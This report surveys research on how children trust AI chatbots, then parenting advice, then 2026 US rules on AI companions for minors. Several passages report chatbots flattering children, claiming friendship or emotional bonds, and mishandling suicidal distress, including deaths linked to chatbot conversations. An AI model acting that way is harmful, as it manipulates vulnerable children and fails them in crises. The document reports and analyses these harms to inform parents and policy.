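In *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (2026), Ozturk, Rajapaksha and colleagues had pupils build their own chatbots. When a pupil's instructions were vague, the software secretly put errors into the replies to teach the pupil to notice them. After six one-hour sessions at a summer camp, the 24 pupils, aged 10 to 13, rated their understanding of AI and their awareness of its errors higher than before, but their tendency to see AI as humanlike did not fall. The study had no comparison group, and pupils who had just enjoyed the camp may have overrated what they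 learned.

The 76 pupils aged 7 to 9 in the same project didn't fill in the survey, but each turned a toy into a talking chatbot and chose how confident it should sound. None chose the lowest setting, and on average they chose a more confident tone than high school students did. Ozturk and colleagues suggest that younger children may trust a chatbot more when it sounds certain. If so, a good first lesson for a seven-year-old is that a confident answer can be wrong.

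Adults can also misunderstand what children mean by "trust". One pupil in the middle group had designed a chatbot to give wrong answers, and still called it "pretty trustworthy" because it did what it was designed to do. A parent will learn more by watching whether a girl checks an answer than by asking whether she trusts AI.

In *Do You Trust It... or Check It?*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2026) watched 12 children aged 8 to 10 play a biology game with an AI helper whose suggestions were partly wrong. In the 11 usable sessions, only one child accepted the suggestion, while five questioned it and three looked for more evidence. The game made it easy to question the AI, because the children first read a card about the topic and formed their own view, and the screen offered questioning the AI as a choice. Parents could do something similar by having a girl read a page about sloths and make a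 guess before she asks the chatbot.

A randomized study of 145 fifth graders, *Fostering Elementary Students' AI Literacy in a Learning Environment*, found that three weeks of working with generative AI improved pupils' ability to use it. The researchers also measured awareness, evaluation and ethics, but not whether pupils grew attached to AI.

Some lessons seem to have the opposite effect from the one the Girl Scouts want. In *Alexa, Can I Program You?* (2021), Van Brummelen, Tabunshchyk and Heng taught 47 students aged 11 to 18 to program Alexa over five days. Afterward the students felt closer to Alexa and thought it more intelligent, but their views of how trustworthy or humanlike it was didn't change significantly. Some of them had received a free Echo Dot, which may have made them like Alexa more. In *Learning Affects Trust* (2022), Van Brummelen, Tian and colleagues ran a two-day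 workshop for children, whose average age was about 14, and their parents. Afterward the group as a whole saw voice assistants as slightly more like a friend and less like a co-worker.

The subject of the lessons may explain the difference. Van Brummelen and colleagues mention a 2021 study in which children trusted robots less after lessons about how robots affect society. Making Alexa do something clever is fun, and it shows children more of what the device can do than what it can't. The ADM+S Centre's *Enhancing primary years AI literacy and ethics* (2026) describes an Australian pilot project closer to the Girl Scouts' concern. It teaches young children that some AI systems tend to "always agree" with them, which is one reason a chatbot can seem like a good friend.

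### Talking and learning together

*How Kids and Teen Actually Use AI* (Gallagher, 2026) notes that 44% of children aged 9 to 17 in the Common Sense Media Census had never talked with a parent about using AI safely. Parents who ask can learn of things a girl might not volunteer, such as something unsuitable that a chatbot showed her.

The best reason to think that talking works better than rules alone comes from research on television. Van Straten and colleagues cite an experiment in which children judged gender stereotypes on television differently after an adult contradicted them. In another, an adult drew children's attention to the victim's feelings in a violent scene, which changed what they thought of the characters and the violence in a way that a limit on viewing hours can't. But the adults commented only on particular programs, which is different from months of family conversation,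 and a chatbot replies to a girl when her parents aren't in the room. The advice to keep talking is plausible and takes little effort to follow, but it is untested for AI.

A little evidence supports joining in. In *Young children's anthropomorphism of an AI chatbot*, the storytelling study that measured brain activity, children who strongly believed that the chatbot could see or hear had less activity in one brain region when a parent joined in. Children with more activity there while alone with the chatbot tended to say afterward that they felt more scared, so a parent's company may help a child make sense of an unfamiliar character. However, the session with both the parent and the chatbot always came last, so the children may have just gotten used to the chatbot. Only 18 children provided usable brain data.

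Parents who don't feel equipped to teach safe AI use may find it easier to learn with their daughters. In the 2022 workshop, the children had more programming experience than their parents, so a mother could let her daughter explain things. But the daughter may not quickly adopt her mother's view of the device. *What Do Children and Parents Want and Perceive in Conversational Agents?* (2022) found that children considered Alexa more humanlike than parents did, both before and after they programmed it.

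The workshop also took about three and a half hours on each of two days. Of the 99 parent-child pairs who expressed interest, only 27 children and 19 parents completed the first survey. Ten minutes with a chatbot after dinner is more realistic, but none of these studies tested anything that brief.

### Time with other people

The advice on offline connection has the best evidence that it could reduce loneliness, though the evidence is about adults. In the Canadian trial, texting a fellow student eased loneliness, but chatting with an AI friend didn't. Because the students were texting, the trial supports contact with people but not offline contact in particular. The Girl Scouts organization also has an interest in recommending in-person activities because it runs them.

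This advice also requires the most from parents. A seven-year-old can't arrange her own visits to friends, and somebody has to drive her to a troop meeting. In the Census, children from poorer households were the most likely to have discussed their feelings with AI, and their parents may have the least money for activities and the least control over their working hours. Parents can, however, put down the phone when a girl wants to talk without spending any money.

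### Should parents forbid AI companions?

The Girl Scouts' five recommendations don't include forbidding anything. Children and Screens' *AI Social Companions and Youth*, a tip sheet from March 2026, gives much of the same advice, such as presenting AI as a tool and not a friend. But it also advises parents to consider prohibiting AI companions, to set device-free times and not to rely on parental controls. Common Sense Media is stricter about emotional support and advises teenagers not to use any chatbot for it.

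The stricter advice has firmer support in one respect, because tests have repeatedly found chatbots mishandling distress and parental alerts failing to arrive. Those faults are reason enough to keep a product away from a young child, even without proof of long-term harm. But a girl banned from companion apps can still confide in ChatGPT or a smart speaker. A ban could also give her a reason to hide a conversation that worried her, which may be why Children and Screens also advises parents to listen without judgment.

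The mother of a six-year-old usually decides which apps are on the tablet, so she can keep AI companions off it without much argument. But a twelve-year-old with her own phone can find one of these apps in minutes, and her mother will probably hear about it only if the two of them are used to talking about AI.

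## What must companies do when children treat AI as a friend?

In December 2026, a federal rule protects children's data, and California and New York require companies to remind children that they are talking to software and to have a procedure for conversations about suicide. No federal, California or New York rule in force stops a device from telling a seven-year-old that it is her friend. New York will ban most friendlike behavior toward minors from January 1, 2027, and California will restrict it from July 1.

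The table shows what each rule probably covers when the user is a girl under 13. Some entries are based on a reading of the legal definitions, which no court appears to have interpreted yet.

| Rule | Speaker with prepared replies | Speaker with a language model | Chatbot | AI toy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COPPA, the federal privacy law (in force) | If meant for children, or if the company knows she is one | Same | Same | Yes |
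| New York's first companion law (in force) | Unlikely | Possibly | If it acts as a companion | Probably |
| California's SB 243 (in force) | Unlikely | Possibly | If it can act as a companion | Probably |
| New York's S 9051 (from January 1, 2027) | Unlikely | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| California's Adam's Law (mostly from July 1, 2027) | Unlikely | Possibly | If it can act as a companion | Probably |

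### Consent and voice recordings

The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) applies to online services meant for children under 13 and to any other service that knows it has a user that young. Before collecting a child's personal information, a company must notify the parents directly and in an online notice, and obtain their verifiable consent, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the law, has tightened the requirements. Its *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2025) gave companies until April 22, 2026 to comply with most of the changes, about a month after Wakefield finished questioning the girls.

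A recording of a child's voice counts as personal information. A company may collect one without a parent's consent if it uses the recording only to answer the child's request and then deletes it immediately. This exception lets a visiting six-year-old ask the speaker for a song, but it poorly suits a long talk about her day that the assistant keeps in memory. The amended rule also protects voiceprints, the measurements that software uses to recognize a person's voice, and requires separate consent before a company passes a child's data to others to train AI. In 2023 Amazon agreed to pay $25 million to settle federal charges that, among other things, it had kept children's Alexa recordings too long.

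COPPA regulates how a company handles what a girl tells its device, but not how the device replies. Once a parent has consented to the data collection, COPPA does not stop a smart speaker from telling a girl that it missed her.

The law also gives companies a reason not to learn a user's age. If a ten-year-old enters a false birth year on a chatbot that requires users to be 13, the company has no duties to her under COPPA until it knows she is younger. Checking ages was also legally risky, because the check could collect a child's data without consent. On February 25, 2026, the FTC announced that it would limit enforcement over such checks if companies followed the rule "in every other respect", according to Davis Polk, another law firm.

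### California

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) in October 2025. It covers AI systems that give humanlike, adaptive replies and can meet a user's social needs, for example by sustaining a relationship over several conversations. The law applies even if a company doesn't market its product as a companion, so a general-purpose chatbot that remembers a girl's troubles probably qualifies.

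Companies' duties are light. If a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human, the company must make clear that it isn't one. The company also needs a procedure for preventing replies that encourage suicide or self-harm, and for referring users who express such thoughts to a crisis service. When it knows a user is a minor, it must tell her that she is talking to AI, take reasonable steps against sexual content, and remind her at least every three hours of continuous use to take a break. Users injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

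A girl who chats for 40 minutes every night would never reach the three-hour reminder. The Answer Detroit's *California governor signs law to protect kids* quotes James Steyer, the head of Common Sense Media, calling the law "basically a Nothing Burger". From July 2027, companies will also have to report each year how many crisis referrals they made, without personal details, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*. They won't have to report how many referrals went to children.

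SB 243 exempts a stand-alone speaker that works as a voice assistant, as long as it doesn't sustain a relationship across conversations or produce replies likely to stir the user's emotions. The Alexa that most girls in the survey knew would probably qualify. Alexa+ is a harder case, since Amazon likens it to a friend. Toys have no exemption, and a toy maker could hardly claim not to know that its users are minors. McQue (2026) reports in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* that technology companies are trying to shape state rules to exempt some of their key products.

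In 2025, Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, the California Legislature's *AB 1064* (2025), which would have kept companion chatbots away from children if companies could foresee certain harmful behavior, such as encouraging self-harm. He considered its restrictions too broad but promised to develop another bill. On September 10, 2026, he signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI supported the bill, according to *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (Lecher, 2026).

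GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reproduces the text. Unless a parent changes the settings, a companion chatbot open to children can't carry memories from one conversation to the next or send push notifications. It also has to limit a child to one hour at a time and two hours a day. Companies must take reasonable measures to stop it from:

- claiming to be human, conscious or capable of emotion
- claiming to understand the child because of a special relationship with her
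- encouraging her to rely on it for emotional support
- flattering her excessively
- discouraging her from telling an appropriate adult about a health or safety problem

The word "friend" isn't on the list. A chatbot could perhaps still call itself her friend if it avoided the other claims.

When a chatbot detects a credible and imminent threat of self-harm, the company can either notify a linked parent account or give the child a direct way to reach a crisis line. Lecher reports that companies will have to alert parents, but the bill doesn't require that. Before the final vote, lawmakers removed several stronger provisions, including a general duty to avoid unreasonable risks to minors, punitive damages and a yearly public report on safety audits (bill history, CalMatters, 2026). Independent auditors will still check the companies, but the attorney general can obtain an audit report only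 for cause and has to keep it confidential.

Adam's Law keeps SB 243's exemption for smart speakers but deletes its special duties toward users known to be minors, including the three-hour reminders. California laws normally take effect on January 1, and the amended section sets no later date for the deletion. Unless another clause postpones it, the reminders will end six months before the new time limits begin.

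### New York

New York's first law on AI companions took effect on November 5, 2025. Companies must detect signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm, direct the user to a crisis service and regularly remind her that she is talking to an AI, according to Flack Broadcasting.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed a much stricter law on October 28, 2026. *New law signed by Hochul bans AI chatbots pretending to be human* (Yanes, 2026) quotes her objecting to chatbots "pretending to be their friend or more". The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) covers generative AI that holds a conversation "via writing or sound" and adapts its replies. It exempts some customer service and workplace tools, but not speakers or toys. Citizen Portal reports that members asked about household devices in the floor debate, and the sponsor warned that adding generative conversation could bring a product under the law.

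The law lists twelve features that companies may not offer to minors. They include replies that:

- suggest the AI is human, alive or has human emotions, even as a fictional character
- state or imply a personal relationship with the user
- present the AI's "personal opinions" or appeal to her emotions
- flatter her
- raise her feelings when that goes beyond a direct response to her message
- use personal matters she mentioned more than 12 hours ago or in an earlier session

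Under these rules, Alexa+ wouldn't be allowed to tell a seven-year-old that it is her friend, and a teddy bear with a language model wouldn't be allowed to tell her that it missed her. The older Alexa is probably outside the law because it doesn't generate its replies, so it could still say "Thanks for asking so nicely!"

The memory limit stops a chatbot from drawing a girl back by asking about last week's lunch. But it could also stop the chatbot from using a remark she made last week to recognize that what she says today is worrying. Chatbots are already bad at recognizing this. Adam's Law avoids the problem by letting companies use earlier information when they need it to keep a child safe.

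Companies can offer the listed features only to people they have determined to be adults. They can accept a user's own word about her age only if she says she is a minor. They must provide more than one way to prove age, including one that either doesn't rely on government ID or keeps the user anonymous. They must delete the information right afterward.

Age checks are difficult on a shared speaker. If Amazon checks a parent's age when the account is set up, it still doesn't know who is talking to the speaker later. It could try to recognize children by voice or turn the features off for the whole household. The attorney general can write more detailed rules and seek up to $25,000 per violation, but the law doesn't give families a right to sue.

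The headline of Tech Times' *New York Bans AI Companion Chatbots for Kids* (2026) overstates the law, because companies can still offer chatbots to children if they remove these features. They had only about two months to remove them between the law's signing and its start date.

### Other states, Congress and the FTC

Utah and Colorado also have chatbot laws, though more general ones, according to JD Supra's *New York Laws “RAISE” the Bar in Addressing AI Safety*. *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026) reports that state legislators had introduced nearly 100 chatbot safety bills by August 2026. President Donald Trump has warned states not to regulate AI.

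Congress has several proposals but has not agreed on any of them. The GUARD Act would ban AI companions for minors nationwide and require chatbots to disclose that they aren't human. It had not passed by June 2026, according to Tech Times. Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026) reports that Senators John Curtis and Adam Schiff announced the SAFE KIDS Act that month, partly because they were concerned that children rely on chatbots for emotional support. A July bill from Senators Andy Kim and Jon Husted would require parental safeguards and prohibit romantic interactions with children, according to News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026).

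The House passed a broader package on children's online safety on June 29, but differences with the Senate left its future unclear (PYMNTS, *House Passes Bipartisan Children's Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects*, 2026). In August a Senate committee advanced four proposals of its own, some on chatbots. Several senators called the House package "toothless" (Law360, *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*). In late October the Associated Press still described Congress as doing little to regulate AI (ABC News, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, 2026).

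In September 2025, the FTC began an inquiry into several companies whose chatbots might harm children. It ordered the companies to provide information, which it can do without accusing them of breaking the law. The agency doesn't appear to have published any findings yet, so parents have learned little from the inquiry so far.

### Lawsuits and new safeguards

State attorneys general can sue without waiting for a chatbot law, because every state already bans deceptive business practices. ABC News reports that eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging that ChatGPT had hurt children and that the company had deceived adults. Florida had sued in June, according to Tech Policy Press, which also reports OpenAI's answer that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections". By December, the suits were still too recent to have changed much, but a ruling for the states could also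 affect speakers and toys.

After lawsuits over the deaths of young users, Character.AI ended open-ended chats for users under 18 in November 2025. Its terms had never allowed American children under 13 to use the service. When Wakefield surveyed the girls in March 2026, they could therefore have had open-ended chats with its characters only by giving a false age or using someone else's account.

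Character.AI announced its bankruptcy on October 12, 2026. Forty-two attorneys general objected to a sale of users' chats, TechSpot reported in November. In early December a buyer won the platform at auction for more than $32 million, subject to court approval. The company says user data will move to the buyer, except for the accounts and data of users under 18. That exception may not protect a twelve-year-old who registered as an adult, because her data would look like an adult's.

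OpenAI has added parental controls and, since January 2026, software that estimates a user's age from how she uses ChatGPT. Tests by the Youth AI Safety Institute showed that such estimates can fail even when a user states her age.

### Should companies keep companion features from minors?

Supporters of a ban often point to deaths. McQue describes Juliana, a Colorado girl who started using AI chatbots at 13 and died by suicide within a year. The California State Assembly's *Protecting Children from Harmful AI Chatbots*, a fact sheet for the vetoed bill, links harmful chatbot features to depression, isolation and self-harm. Individual deaths can't show how often chatbots cause harm, and the studies of loneliness found small effects at most.

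There is a better argument for a ban, even without proof of such harm. A chatbot can explain fractions or suggest what to do at lunch tomorrow without telling a girl that it loves her. The children in Kim and colleagues' experiment still rated the less affectionate chatbot fairly helpful. If the affection adds little for the child and the company can remove it, even a modest risk may justify a ban. Parents can't easily remove it themselves, because they don't write the replies and rarely hear them.

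Opponents answer that such laws cover far more than affection. The Business Council's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, a New York business group's memo on an earlier version of the bill, argues that the bill would in effect cut minors off from educational and general-purpose tools. The signed text raises the same concern. A toy that plays a talking dragon might break the law, since a dragon is a fictional character that is alive. A chatbot that tells a girl which of her two poems it prefers might also break it. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told the Associated Press that the law doesn't make clear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". A cautious company might give children a duller chatbot than lawmakers intended, or not offer them one at all.

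The privacy objection is that a company can't find the children among its users without checking adults too. Suppose 100 of 1,000 users are minors and age-estimation software is right 90% of the time. It flags 90 minors and 90 adults, and misses 10 minors. Half of the people the company asks for proof of age are then adults, and some of them would have to send a selfie or an ID to a company that already has their private conversations. Deletion rules reduce the danger, but users have to trust companies to follow them.

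Companies can avoid much of the problem of checking ages by giving everyone the safer version. Adam's Law explicitly allows a company to apply its protections for children to all users instead of determining their ages, and New York requires age checks only for people who get the features it bans for children. Some adults would then lose companions they value.

The free speech question is harder to settle. In 2011 the US Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling violent video games to minors, but in 2025 it upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on pornographic websites. In May 2025, at an early stage of a suit against Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech. Higher courts may disagree, and New York's list is easier to challenge than California's because it is vague.

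The most sympathetic argument against these laws concerns isolated children. A sixteen-year-old whose parents won't discuss her feelings may lose something she values if her chatbot can no longer remember her. But neither state bars a chatbot from answering when a child writes that she is sad, and Adam's Law expressly allows information about abuse, neglect and bullying. For girls under 13, whose idea of what a machine can feel is still developing, it seems a small loss if a chatbot can't claim to be their friend. New York's law protects them better when they use kitchen speakers, where the youngest are most likely to talk to AI, but California's is less likely to prevent a useful reply. A law with New York's coverage and California's narrower list of banned behavior would probably serve the girls in the survey better than either.
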